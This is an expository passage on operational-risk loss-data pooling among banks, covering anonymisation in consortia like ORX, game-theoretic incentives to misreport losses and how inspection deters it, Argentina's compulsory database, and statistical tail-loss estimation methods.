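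A pool can also alter the amounts. Kiss and Homolya say that banks send scaling factors, which the custodian may use to disguise the source. Showing each loss as a share of the bank's income may not hide the source, because banks publish their income. If the Budapest bank earned €1.2 billion, its record would show 15%, and a reader could get the same percentage by dividing the newspaper's €180 million by the bank's published income. A secret factor would prevent this, but then other members would not know how many euros the bank had lost.

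### Why descriptions are harder to hide

Many pools also ask for a written description of the event. Kiss and Homolya point out that a description may hint at which bank wrote it, and that removing every hint may leave little for others to learn from. They think some trade-off is unavoidable.

In the Budapest case, the bank might write that "Borrowers pledged grain that did not exist, using forged receipts from a warehouse our staff never visited." Another bank that lends against grain could respond by sending someone to inspect the warehouses. But anyone who had read about the fraud would recognise it, even if the pool had rounded the amount. "Borrowers used forged collateral documents" would be safer because it fits many frauds, but it omits the failed control, which was that nobody checked the grain.

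Codes are easier to protect than written descriptions because the custodian can apply one rule to all of them, such as replacing each country with its region. In a description, a warehouse, a product's nickname or an unusual sequence of events may identify a bank, so someone has to read each one. That person also needs to consider what newspapers have reported and what they might report after the pool releases the record. Hiding a bank's identity is therefore harder for pools meant mainly for learning, like Britain's GOLD, than for pools meant mainly for statistics.

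### The exemption for lawsuits

Removing names does not protect a bank from an opponent in court. A person suing the bank knows the type of claim, the country and roughly when the events took place, so they can recognise the record more easily than almost anyone else. If the record showed that the bank had set aside €300 million, the person would be unlikely to settle for €100 million. Coarser categories also cannot stop a court from ordering the bank to hand over its own copy of what it sent to the pool.

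ORX let a bank wait until its case was settled before reporting a provision, which guarded against both dangers. This exception did not cover lawyers' fees, so a member might see that some bank was fighting a case but not how much it expected to lose.

### Who may see the data

A journalist or a claimant's lawyer can't do the matching described above because it requires the event records, which ORX does not publish. ORX says its members can read the records line by line and download them for their own analysis. The table gives the 2026 prices that ORX has published.

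| Reader | What they can see | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| ORX member | Event records, benchmarks and full reports | £47,250 a year, a £59,500 joining fee, and its own losses |
| Subscriber to a regional exchange | Data and reports for that region | Its own losses, but it need not be a member |
| ORX Lite subscriber | Annual loss reports | £10,250 a year, no losses required |
| Buyer of a single report | One annual report | £1,500 for the 2024 edition |
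| General public | A summary of the annual report | Free |

A member therefore pays £106,750 in its first year, and its own losses go into the same database as everyone else's. This probably discourages banks from exposing each other, since their own losses could be exposed in turn. The regional exchanges are open to more firms and may be easier to search, because every record in the Canadian exchange concerns Canada, regardless of its region field. Their participants may also add detail by agreeing to finer categories or a lower threshold than the global database uses.

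Researchers sometimes get closer to the underlying data than the table suggests. Aldasoro and colleagues worked with more than 700,000 event records from 74 large banks. They thank Steve Bishop and Luke Carrivick, who have both worked at ORX, for comments. The paper's published results are averages and totals, so readers can't look up individual events.

The public sees figures such as those in ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), which draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion. A loss the size of the one in Budapest would be less than 0.03% of that total, but it would be easier to notice in a smaller category. ORX reports that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled in 2025, and a few very large outages could cause such an increase. A reader who remembered such an outage from the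 news might reasonably guess that it was in the data.

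## Why would a bank report its worst losses truthfully?

A bank in a pool receives the other banks' records even if its own submission is incomplete. By leaving out its worst loss, it avoids the risk that someone will recognise the record, and it still gets nearly everything it joined for. If every member did this, the pool would hold only minor losses, and the banks would learn nothing from it about rare, severe ones.

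### What reporting costs and what it brings

Staff time is the most visible cost. Bryce, Webb and Adams interviewed operational risk staff at a large British financial institution for *Internal loss data collection implementation*. One recalled that the retail side once had "two, maybe three bodies" and now had many. But the institution needed most of these people whether or not it joined a pool, because the Basel II rules required a bank that modelled its own capital to record its losses. All the interviewees said regulation had been key to their function's growth, although one thought the motive had since moved on from compliance. A pool adds only the work of converting records into its codes and answering its queries.

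Kiss and Homolya leave the cost of collecting data out of their model. In their view, banks are reluctant to report losses because they dislike giving away the information and fear that it will leak. A leak could help someone suing the bank and could drive away investors and customers.

In return, a member gets data it could not collect alone. By 2009, ORX's 52 members had pooled 115,000 events worth €38 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *For Your Information* (2009), which compared this to how airlines share information. One member quoted by ORX compares its losses with those of its peers to decide where to spend money on prevention. Under Basel II, outside data also helped a bank qualify for the AMA, which could lower its capital charge.

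None of these benefits depends on the member's own honesty. A bank that hides a loss can still compare itself with its peers and use their losses in its capital model. ORX members see data only for the business categories they report on, which stops a bank from taking data without giving any. But a bank that submits 300 small retail losses and withholds one of €80 million would still see everyone else's retail losses.

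### How share prices react when a loss becomes public

Economists have estimated the harm from publicity with event studies, which measure how far a share price moves around an announcement after adjusting for the wider market. If a bank worth €10 billion announces a loss of €50 million, its shares should fall by about 0.5% from the lost money alone. Researchers usually interpret any further fall as damage to the bank's reputation.

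Cummins, Lewis and Wei (2006), in *The market value impact of operational loss events*, studied public losses of at least $10 million between 1978 and 2003, 403 at US banks and 89 at US insurers. They found that market value fell by significantly more than the loss. In their earlier slides, *The Market Value Impact of Operational Risk Events* (2005), bank shares fell by an average of 1.1% more than expected in the five trading days around the announcement. Insurers' shares fell by 4.1% from the day before the announcement to 20 days after it. In the slides' regressions, each dollar of loss went with a fall in market value of roughly $3.60 to $5.30 for banks and $2.70 for insurers. These estimates are rough, since the regressions explained less than 15% of the variation in market losses.

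In *Measuring Reputational Risk* (2005), Perry and de Fontnouvelle studied how 115 losses at financial firms worldwide between 1974 and 2004 affected the firms' market value. They included a loss only if the firm announced a precise amount at about the same time as the news, nobody had reported the loss before, and no other obvious news could have moved the shares. Market value fell by about the size of the loss when the cause was external, but by 2.4 to 3 times the loss for internal fraud, depending on how many days they counted. They suggest that fraud by an employee may lead investors to think the firm's controls are weak, whereas a flood or a robbery need not.

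They also found that, at firms where shareholders had strong rights over managers, market value fell by more than six times the loss after an internal fraud. But they could measure shareholder rights for only 40% of their sample, or fewer than 50 events of all kinds, so this figure is much less reliable. Their criteria excluded every lawsuit, because nobody knows the cost of a lawsuit on the day it begins. The study therefore can't show how investors react to claims over mis-selling. Cummins and colleagues included deceptive sales, and found that these hurt share prices no more than other events did.

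Gillet, Hübner and Plunus reached a similar result in *Operational Risk and Reputation in the Financial Industry* (2010), which examined 154 events from 1990 to 2004 at firms listed on the main European and American exchanges. Shares fell on the day of the announcement, trading volumes rose, and in cases of internal fraud the fall in market value exceeded the announced loss. The effect was proportionally greater when the loss was a larger fraction of the firm's net profit.

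The three studies are less independent than they seem, because their samples probably share many events. Perry and de Fontnouvelle used two commercial databases of public losses. One was a later version of the database that Cummins and colleagues used, and Gillet and colleagues used the other. All three studies also cover only losses that became public, which may be the more scandalous ones.

A bank's decision to report a loss depends on how much reporting raises the chance of publicity. Suppose a bank worth €10 billion loses €50 million after tax to a dishonest employee. On Perry and de Fontnouvelle's estimates, publicity would cut its market value by €120 million to €150 million, which is €70 million to €100 million more than the loss. If sending the record to a pool raised the chance of publicity by one in a thousand, the expected cost would be €70,000 to €100,000, less than ORX charges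 a new member in its first year.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but the added risk is probably small for the largest losses because, as Kiss and Homolya point out, these tend to reach the press anyway. A bank may still care when the news comes out and how it can present it, and Kiss and Homolya expect this to produce late and distorted reports.

### Why hiding a loss pays in a single round

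Kiss and Homolya treat reporting as a game between banks. In each period a bank may have a large loss. Small losses are routine, and reporting them has no cost. Reporting a large loss has a cost, *c*, which covers the bank's reluctance and the risk of a leak. The pool's data is worth 1 to the bank if all the other banks report truthfully, and only *k* if any of them misreports. They assume that *c* is less than 1, so a pool of truthful banks is worth joining, and that *k* is less than *c*, so a truthful bank would be better off outside a pool where others misreport.

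The table shows the payoffs for a bank that has just had a large loss, with illustrative values of 0.4 for *c* and 0.1 for *k*.

| | The others report truthfully | The others hide their large losses |
|---|---|---|
| The bank reports its loss | 0.6 (1 − *c*) | −0.3 (*k* − *c*) |
| The bank hides its loss | 1 | 0 |

If the others are truthful, the bank gets 1 by hiding its loss and 0.6 by reporting it. If the others hide theirs, it gets 0 by hiding and −0.3 by reporting. Hiding is better in both cases, so every bank with a large loss hides it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they all end up with 0 when each would have had 0.6 if all had been truthful.

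The result depends on reporting having some cost, *c*. If *c* were zero, no bank would have a reason to hide anything. Protections that make a record harder to recognise lower *c*, and so make honesty more likely. The assumption that one dishonest member spoils the data for everyone is less realistic. In a pool of 80 banks, one missing fraud would barely change the statistics, so a single lie does less harm than the model implies, but the other banks are also less likely to notice it.

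### Repetition makes honesty possible

Banks report every quarter for years, so a bank that misreports today may suffer for it later. Kiss and Homolya show that truthful reporting can last in this repeated setting if the banks follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which each bank reports truthfully until it notices that another has misreported, and then misreports forever.

Numbers from their later example illustrate how strong this threat is. In that example, a benefit in the next period is worth 90% of the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.9), and each bank has a one in ten chance of a large loss per period. A benefit of 1 in every period is then worth 10 in total. With *c* at 0.4, reporting costs a bank an expected 0.04 per period, or 0.4 in total, so honest membership is worth 9.6. A bank that hides a loss gets 1 now and nothing once the others retaliate. Even if they took twelve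 more periods to notice, it would collect only about 7.5.

The threat works only if banks can tell that someone has cheated. Kiss and Homolya imagine a wave of card fraud that everyone knows has hit several banks. If few such losses appear in the pool, members will suspect that some bank has left its losses out. They can't tell which one, so they can only punish everybody, including the honest banks. They would have no such clue if a bank left out a loss that affected it alone and never reached the press. The threat fails if misreporting takes too long to come to light.

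Even when the threat works, honest reporting is only one possible outcome. If every bank expects the others to hide their losses, a bank that reports its own takes on the burden of disclosure and gets poor data in return, so it has no reason to be the first to report honestly. Kiss and Homolya think that norms and trust have led banks in existing pools to report honestly, and that banks in a new pool might hide their losses if it is set up in a country where they trust each other less.

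### How often would someone need to inspect?

Kiss and Homolya then add a supervisor who examines each bank with a fixed probability in each period and shuts out any bank caught hiding a large loss, so the banks no longer need to punish each other. An inspection can catch a bank only in a period when it has a large loss to hide. If the chance of such a loss is 0.1 and the chance of an inspection is 0.5, the two coincide in one period out of 20 on average.

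Kiss and Homolya simplify by assuming that the supervisor catches the bank after exactly *n* periods, the average time to detection. With permanent exclusion and constant costs and benefits, their condition for honesty reduces to *c* < 0.9ⁿ / 0.1, where *c* is the cost of reporting as a share of the benefit. When *n* is 20, the right-hand side is 1.22. Since *c* is always below 1, the threat of exclusion deters every bank. If the chance of inspection is 0.2, *n* rises to 50 and the right-hand side falls to 0.05, so the threat works only on banks whose *c* is below about 5%.

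These figures are recalculated because Kiss and Homolya show their results only in a chart. They conclude that the supervisor can inspect rarely, which would protect anonymity, as long as banks believe they might be found out. Their formula doesn't support this, because with their values the chance of inspection has to be about 0.46 to deter every bank, which means inspecting each one nearly every second period.

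Their conclusion is more reasonable than the formula suggests, because the supervisor won't always take the average time to catch a bank. With inspection at 0.2, there is an 18% chance of catching the bank within ten periods, when it still has most of its benefits to lose. The calculation can allow for this variation in timing. A bank that hides a large loss saves *c* immediately. With probability *q*, the supervisor inspects it in that period and it loses its future membership, worth 0.9 × (10 − *c*) today. The bank therefore does better by reporting honestly if *c* is less than 9*q* / (1 + 0.9*q*). The table compares the two methods, again assuming permanent exclusion.

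| Chance of inspection per period | Highest cost the threat can overcome, using the average date | Highest cost, allowing the date to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any cost below the benefit | Any cost below the benefit |
| 0.2 | 5% of the benefit | Any cost below the benefit |
| 0.1 | Less than 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.05 | Practically zero | 43% |

Under the second method, a chance of inspection of about 0.12 per period, or about one inspection every eight periods, is enough to deter every bank from misreporting. If the chance is 0.2, a ten-period exclusion is enough, so exclusion doesn't need to be permanent.

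Both methods assume that an inspection always finds the hidden loss. If it found only half of them, the supervisor would have to inspect twice as often. They also assume that an excluded bank loses the whole benefit of the pool, but a long-standing member would keep the records it had already downloaded and lose only the new ones. Kiss and Homolya allow that data may become less valuable over time, and exclusion is a weaker threat if it does. But they intend exclusion to stand for a wider stigma, in which other banks also refuse to deal with the cheat elsewhere, which would strengthen the threat.

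### Why pools don't use fines

Kiss and Homolya show that a fine can work where exclusion can't. A large enough fine would keep every bank honest no matter how rare inspections are, so no bank would ever have to pay it. If the date of inspection can vary, the fine must be larger than the cost of reporting divided by the chance of inspection. If reporting costs 0.4 of one period's benefit and the chance of inspection is 0.2, the fine must exceed two periods' benefit. If the chance is 0.01, it must exceed 40 periods' benefit.

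A voluntary pool would have trouble collecting a fine of 40, because membership is worth less than 10 to the bank in this example, so the bank would rather leave. The pool would need a contract that binds former members, or a regulator to enforce the fine. Kiss and Homolya know of no pool that fines its members. They suggest that banks may see fines as harmful to cooperation, since a bank that can pay for breaking a rule may stop feeling obliged to follow it.

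### Large banks, small banks and competition

Kiss and Homolya's model gives every bank the same benefit, but in practice a large bank supplies more data than it gets back. If one large bank with 1,000 losses formed a pool with ten small banks that had 50 each, the large bank would receive 500 new records, half as many as it already had. Each small bank would receive 1,450, 29 times its own total. The small banks would be free riding to some extent, even if they reported everything, because most of what they learned would come from the large bank's failures. ORX's rule about categories doesn't prevent this, since a bank with 50 retail losses can see the same retail data as a bank that supplied 1,000.

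This weakens the threat of exclusion. If a large bank values the data half as much as a small one does, exclusion can only deter it from hiding losses that are half as costly to report. Excluding a large bank would also hurt the remaining members most, and Kiss and Homolya acknowledge that exclusion could make the data less representative. A large bank may therefore doubt that the others would expel it. One solution is to pool data among similar banks, as the German savings banks and cooperative banks do.

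Banks also worry about helping their rivals. Many Latin American banks feared sharing data "for competitive reasons", according to *LatAm central banks push op risk loss databases*, a Risk.net article. If competitors learned of a bank's weaknesses, they could use them to win its customers.

Competition law is a different concern because it restricts exchanges of information that help rivals coordinate, especially on future prices. Loss records should carry a fairly low risk because they describe past mistakes and are anonymous. The gross income that members report for each business line is more sensitive because it would show rivals where a bank makes its money, so a pool has good reason to release only combined figures. A pool that refused some banks could also face complaints that it gave its members an unfair advantage. *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture* reported that ORX's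 founders planned to admit any bank subject to Basel II, which makes that complaint harder to sustain.

### What happened when reporting was compulsory

Argentina made it compulsory for banks to join its pooled loss database, which Delfiner (2016) describes in *Criterios para la agregación de datos sobre eventos operacionales*. The central bank issued the reporting rules in February 2009, after consulting a group of banks, and has collected data on loss events every quarter since January 2010. By June 2016 the database held more than 450,000 events, with losses of over 10 billion pesos.

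The planners had always meant to return the combined data to the banks, but by 2016 the central bank still hadn't. It had published a report with totals up to 2012, and Delfiner thought the central bank was unlikely to release anonymised records soon. Some of the banks most active on the subject had hired outside firms to provide pooled data. Delfiner proposed that a third party the banks trusted, not the central bank, should run a consortium using records the banks were already sending.

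The data was also uneven. Some banks started years after others, and the number of reported events kept climbing as banks got better at finding them. Banks grouped repeated small losses, such as cash shortages, by the week, the month or the year. Some reported a single provision for a whole year's lawsuits, which made them look like one enormous loss. Most banks classified losses on pension payments as external fraud, but others put them under clients and products or under execution. The central bank published answers to common questions about classification for only a short time.

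Delfiner blames these problems on inexperience and unclear rules, and does not accuse the banks of hiding losses. Kiss and Homolya cite a warning by the journalist John Rumsey that banks in countries with compulsory databases may conceal information because they fear it will not stay confidential. That is plausible for Argentina, where compulsion produced a large database, but the supervisor sees every record under the bank's name and the banks get little in return. In the model's terms, the benefit of the pool is close to zero, so exclusion would not be a punishment, and only the supervisor's other powers can keep the banks honest.

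The system was still running in February 2024, when the central bank's *Comunicación "A" 7971* lengthened the field for loss amounts, presumably because inflation had added digits to the figures. In its rules, however, the central bank asks banks to include other banks' losses in their own event databases only "if possible".

### Is there evidence that banks misreport?

Italy's DIPO, which checks its members' reports against public sources, is the closest match to the model's supervisor. Kiss and Homolya think that the Banca d'Italia's ability to request the data also puts strong moral pressure on members. But DIPO's checks against public sources can find only losses that are already public, so they would miss a €5 million fraud that a bank settled quietly. The Banca d'Italia could find that fraud by inspecting the bank's books, but Kiss and Homolya do not say whether it compares those books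 with DIPO's records, or how often DIPO's own checks have found a missing loss.

Other pools appear to rely more on good faith. Members of Britain's GOLD promised to supply data "to the best of their institutional ability", and the agreement set out no penalty for failing to do so. Kiss and Homolya have heard of pools suspending members that misreported, and readmitting them once they uploaded the missing data, but could not document a case.

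The lack of published evidence that banks misreport is only weak support for the quality of the pools' data, because some custodians have no way to catch an omission, and a pool that did catch a member would have little reason to announce it. There is also no published evidence that banks report everything. A supervisor could settle the question by sampling large losses from several banks' internal records and counting how many had reached the pool. Counting only losses that had appeared in newspapers would be easier, but it would miss the losses that banks can most easily hide.

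## How does pooled data help estimate losses no single bank has seen?

Even if every member of a pool reports honestly, the pool may contain no example of the event that worries them most. A long enough record without the event still helps put an upper limit on how often it happens. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *n* years of observation, its rate is probably below 3/*n* a year. The 3 comes from the usual 95% confidence level. If an event happens at random *r* times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

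A bank that has gone ten years without a ruinous fraud can say only that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year, or about one fraud every three years. If 80 banks have all gone ten years without one, they have 800 years of observation together, and the limit falls to just under 0.004 a year, or one fraud per bank every 267 years.

The second limit applies to the average rate across the 80 banks, so one badly run bank could have a rate close to 0.3 a year, and the clean record would still be unsurprising if the other 79 faced almost no risk. The record may also be clean because some losses are missing from it. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, point out that external databases usually lack the losses of companies that collapsed. If a fraud destroys a bank, as Leeson's did, the bank may never report the loss.

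A pool usually holds some severe losses, though, and its members want to know how large the next one could be as well as how often to expect such losses.

### From single losses to a year's total

Banks that used the advanced measurement approach mostly relied on the loss distribution approach. A bank first sorts its losses into as many as 56 cells, one for each combination of Basel II's eight business lines and seven event types. It then estimates two distributions for each cell. The frequency distribution gives the chance of each possible number of losses in a year, and the severity distribution gives the chance that a loss exceeds any particular amount.

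Banks often model loss frequency with the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If a cell averages 0.5 large losses a year, the Poisson distribution gives a 61% chance of none next year, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of two or more.

The bank combines the two distributions by simulation. A computer draws the number of losses for one imaginary year, draws a size for each, and adds them up. It repeats this for, say, a million years. The 1,000th largest total is the 99.9% quantile, the amount that a year's losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years. Basel II set the capital charge at this level.

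The bank also needed a figure for all its cells together. If it could not justify an estimate of how losses in different cells move together, it had to add up the cells' quantiles, as though every cell had its worst year in 1,000 at the same time.

Reading the quantile directly from past losses, without fitting distributions, would take more losses than a bank could realistically collect. Shevchenko and Peters assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve, and give those logarithms a standard deviation of 2. They calculate that a bank would then need 140,986 losses to estimate the 99.9% quantile of a single loss to within 10%. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error would be larger than the estimate itself. The capital rule concerns a year's total losses, which takes even more data to estimate. For a cell with ten losses a year, the bank would need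 about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records.

They concluded that even the largest external databases were too small. ORX's database has since passed a million events, but these are spread over every business line and event type, and some combinations of the two have almost none. In 2004, 23 American banks gave their regulators data showing more than 18,000 losses a year of at least $10,000 each. According to the breakdown that Shevchenko and Peters reproduce, internal fraud in corporate finance made up about 0.01% of these, or roughly two a year across all 23 banks.

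Banks have to fit a curve to the losses they have recorded and extend it to losses they have never seen. Pooled data helps them choose the curve.

### Allowing for the small losses that nobody reported

A pool's reporting threshold distorts the curve unless the bank corrects for it. In an invented example, a cell's losses follow a lognormal distribution with a median of €30,000 and the same spread as before. About 42% of them fall below the €20,000 threshold, so the pool receives about 58 of every 100 losses. The median of those 58 is about €91,000, roughly three times the true median. A bank that fitted a curve to them without a correction would think losses were much larger and rarer than they are.

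*On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (Hadley, Joe and Nolde, 2018) describes the standard correction. For each candidate curve, the bank calculates how probable the reported amounts are, given that each exceeded the threshold. To do this, it divides *f*(*x*), the curve's density at a loss of *x*, by 1 − *F*(*τ*), where *F*(*τ*) is the share of losses that the curve places below the threshold *τ*. It then picks the curve that makes the reported losses most probable, which also gives an estimate of the missing share. In the example, the correct curve implies that 42% are missing, so the bank divides 58 by 0.58 and recovers the original 100.

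The correction assumes that small losses follow the same curve as large ones, which the bank can't check because it has no data on the small ones. Hadley and colleagues treat an estimated missing share above 50% as a sign that the bank has chosen an unsuitable curve. As an easy improvement, they suggest that banks count the losses below the threshold without recording the amounts. In their simulations, this count made the estimates of the missing share more accurate.

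Thresholds cause a further problem when a bank merges its own data with a pool's. If the bank records losses from €10,000 and the pool from €20,000, Hadley and colleagues say the bank may have to apply the higher threshold to both, and so discard its own data on losses below €20,000.

### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

A curve that fits thousands of ordinary losses well may still fit the few enormous ones badly, because the ordinary losses dominate the fit. The peaks-over-threshold method therefore fits a separate curve to the largest losses. The bank picks a high threshold, such as €1 million, and fits this curve to the amounts by which losses exceed it.

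Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2011), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, explain the theorem behind the method. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The bank therefore doesn't need to know how its smaller losses behave. For a loss that has already passed the threshold *u*, the chance that it also exceeds a larger amount *x* is

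(1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, β, sets the general size of the excess. The tail shape, ξ, determines how slowly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases. If the threshold and the scale are both €1 million, a loss above the threshold has about a one in four million chance of exceeding €100 million when the tail shape is 0.2, and a one in 240 chance when it is 0.8.

The theorem holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. But a higher threshold leaves fewer losses to fit. This trade-off is easier for a pool than for a single bank, because a pool can set a high threshold and still have hundreds of losses above it.

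Suppose that a bank has 0.5 losses above €1 million a year, with a scale of €1 million and a tail shape of 0.8. It wants to know the size of loss that it should expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. In that time it would have about 500 losses above €1 million, so it needs the amount that one in 500 of them exceeds. Setting the chance in the formula to 1/500 and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *u* + (β/ξ)(500^ξ − 1)

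Since 500^0.8 is about 144, the second term is €179 million, and adding the threshold gives €180 million. This is also roughly the 99.9% quantile of the bank's total yearly loss, because a single huge loss usually accounts for most of the losses in a very bad year. Horbenko and colleagues credit this shortcut, the single-loss approximation, to Böcker and Klüppelberg.

The estimated 1-in-1,000-year loss depends heavily on the tail shape. With everything else unchanged, it is about €69 million for a shape of 0.6 and €500 million for a shape of 1.0. A bank with only its own data could argue for either figure, because it would have only five losses above €1 million from the past ten years.

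With maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, the standard error of the tail shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses above the threshold. The table applies this formula to ten years of data from pools of different sizes, assuming every bank has the same risk as the one in the example. The last two columns show the results for one standard error in either direction.

| Data | Losses above €1 million | Standard error of the shape | Range of the shape | Range of the 1-in-1,000-year loss |
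|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | 5 | 0.8 | 0 to 1.6 | €7 million to €13 billion |
| 8 banks | 40 | 0.28 | 0.52 to 1.08 | €47 million to €780 million |
| 80 banks | 400 | 0.09 | 0.71 to 0.89 | €116 million to €283 million |

The formula is unreliable with only five losses, but no better formula would make so few losses informative. The bank's own data is consistent with both a trivial loss and one that would destroy the bank. The 80 banks can say that the figure is in the low hundreds of millions, although the top of their range is more than twice the bottom. With two standard errors instead of one, which is closer to the usual 95% confidence level, the range would run from about €75 million to €450 million. Halving the standard error would take four times as many losses, and few pools could recruit another 240 banks.

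The table treats the scale as known, but this makes little difference. A fit that overstates the shape tends to understate the scale, so the two errors partly cancel, and allowing for errors in both gives a range of about €120 million to €270 million. The assumption that all 80 banks share one curve matters much more. If they don't, the pool gives a precise estimate that may be wrong for any particular bank.

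The banks also still have to extrapolate after pooling their data. In 800 years of combined observation, they would expect only 0.8 losses larger than €180 million, so they might well have seen none. Pooling gives them many more losses between €1 million and €50 million, which they can use to estimate the shape of the curve, but they still rely on the theorem for the part of the curve that matters most for capital.

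Some of the losses in a pool may be freak events that could never happen again. Horbenko and colleagues warn that five such losses in a sample of 5,000 are enough to ruin an estimate of the 99.9% quantile, and that using maximum likelihood does not prevent this. They recommend robust methods, which limit how far any single loss can move the estimate. These methods are less precise when the data contains no freak losses. They may also play down a loss that was a real warning, and the researchers accept that nobody can reliably tell the two kinds apart.

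### Combining the bank's own losses with the pool's

A bank that used only the pool's data would ignore information about its own losses, business and controls. Basel II required banks under the advanced measurement approach to use their own losses, relevant external data, scenario analysis (structured guesses by the bank's experts) and information about their business and controls, but it did not specify how to combine them. Banks often estimated frequency from their own losses alone and severity from a mixture of their own and other banks' losses. Others took a weighted average of the two sources, with weights chosen by an expert.

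Shevchenko and Peters describe a less arbitrary rule, which weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance (the square of its standard error). In the worked example, the bank's own estimate of the tail shape has a standard error of 0.8 and the pool's has a standard error of 0.09, so the bank's estimate would get a weight of only about 1%. But the rule assumes that both estimates are right on average for this bank, and Shevchenko and Peters doubt that external data meets that condition.

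A Bayesian method starts with the industry's data and gives the bank's own experience more weight as it accumulates. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) describes one that also includes expert opinion.

Their example starts from industry data, in which the average bank has 0.5 losses a year in a certain cell. Banks differ, so they assume a two in three chance that any particular bank's rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. They express this as a gamma distribution, a curve often used for unknown rates. When a bank adds its own record, the estimate becomes

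(3.4 + the bank's losses) / (6.8 + the bank's years of data)

The industry data therefore has the same weight as 6.8 years of the bank's own history containing 3.4 losses. If the bank has no losses in its first year, its estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.44 losses a year, and then to 0.39 after a second year without losses. A bank using only its own data would have estimated zero both times.

Including the expert's estimate requires a more complicated formula, which Lambrigger and colleagues derive by assuming that the expert's guesses are right on average, with a standard deviation of half the true rate. They simulate 15 years of losses for a bank whose true rate is 0.6, a little worse than average, and whose expert guesses 0.7. They also test an expert who is far too optimistic and guesses 0.4. They show most of their results in charts, so the numbers below come from applying their formulas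 to their simulated data.

| Information used | At the start | After 4 years, with no losses | After 10 years, with 4 losses | After 15 years, with 10 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's losses only | None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Industry data and the bank's losses | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Both, and an expert who guesses 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Both, and an expert who guesses 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

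The outside information is most useful in the early years. After four years without a loss, the estimate from the bank's own record is zero, while the estimate with industry data and the better expert is 0.50. Even the optimistic expert improves the estimate at that point, from 0.32 to 0.38. By the fifteenth year the expert no longer helps, and the most accurate estimate uses only industry data and the bank's losses. These figures come from one simulated history, although Lambrigger and colleagues say the pattern is typical.

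The method assumes that the expert forms an opinion without looking at the bank's losses. But an expert on a bank's fraud risk has almost certainly read its fraud reports, so the method would count the same evidence twice. Lambrigger and colleagues also note that only a regulator, who sees the whole market, could tell whether a bank's experts were biased.

The same approach applies to severity. In this example, the tail index is 1/ξ, so a higher index means fewer very large losses. The true index is 4, the industry average is 4.5 and the expert's guess is 3.5. The bank's first four losses alone give an estimate of 4.7. The fifth loss is 2.66 times the threshold, which is large for this curve, and it lowers that estimate to 2.7. When the estimate also includes the industry data and the expert's guess, the same loss lowers it only from 4.3 to 3.4. A bank that used only its own data would have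 had to raise its capital sharply because of one loss.

*A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) uses a related method from insurance. It moves the estimate for each cell towards the bank's average, and the bank's average towards the industry's. The adjustment is larger when there are few losses and when the cells or banks seem to resemble each other.

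The illustration has ten cells with ten losses each, all above $1 million. Estimated separately, the cells' tail indices range from 1.28 to 6.96, although the experts in the example see no difference between the cells. The bank's average is 3.157. Giving the industry figure, assumed to be 5.0, a weight of about 22% raises that average to 3.558, which would lower the bank's required capital.

The effect on the riskiest cell is much greater. Its index rises from 1.28 to 2.32 when the method takes account of the bank's other cells, and to 2.54 when it adds the industry data. If this cell had one loss above $1 million every two years, its 1-in-1,000-year loss would fall from $128 million to $15 million and then to $12 million. The lower estimates are reasonable if the two large losses among the cell's ten, of $9 million and $4.4 million, were bad luck, but they miss most of the risk if the cell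 really is more dangerous than the others.

All these methods assume a particular family of curves. Shevchenko and Peters also describe a method without that assumption, based on a Dirichlet process. An expert sketches the whole severity distribution, and the bank decides how many real losses the sketch should count as. In their example, the expert thinks that 10% of losses will exceed $120 million and none will exceed $600 million, and the sketch counts as ten losses. The bank then records eight real losses, three of them above $120 million, so the new estimate is (1 + 3)/18, or about 22%. A bank could use a pool's data instead of the expert's sketch. But the method assigns zero probability to a loss above $600 million until one occurs, so it is least useful for losses that nobody has seen.

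### When the average loss is infinite

In the generalised Pareto distribution, the average excess over the threshold is β/(1 − ξ), where β is the scale and ξ is the shape, provided the shape is below 1. With a scale of €1 million, the average is €2.5 million for a shape of 0.6, €5 million for 0.8 and €100 million for 0.99. For a shape of 1 or more, there is no finite average. Any real set of losses still has an average, but it doesn't converge as the set grows, because occasionally a loss is large enough to push it up again. With a shape of 1.25, a pool 16 times as large would typically show an average loss about twice as high.

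In 2002 the Basel Committee collected more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, which Moscadelli (2004), of the Bank of Italy, analysed in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*. Horbenko and colleagues cite his work as evidence that pooled losses may have no finite average. They contrast it with evidence from individual banks, whose losses seem to have a finite average but an infinite variance (a tail shape between 0.5 and 1). Pooling banks of different sizes and risks can itself make the tail look heavier than a typical member's.

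If the average loss is infinite, a bank can need more capital for two businesses together than for the two separately. Suppose the two businesses are identical and independent. Together they have twice as many large losses as one of them, which by the formula above multiplies the 1-in-1,000-year loss by about 2^ξ. With a shape of 0.8 the multiple is 1.74, so the bank needs less capital than the two businesses would need separately. With a shape of 1.25 it is 2.38, so the bank needs more, and diversification appears to increase the risk. Adding up the cells' quantiles, which looked like the cautious choice, would then give the bank too little capital. Shevchenko and Peters warn that the true figure can exceed the sum, and often does when tails are heavy.

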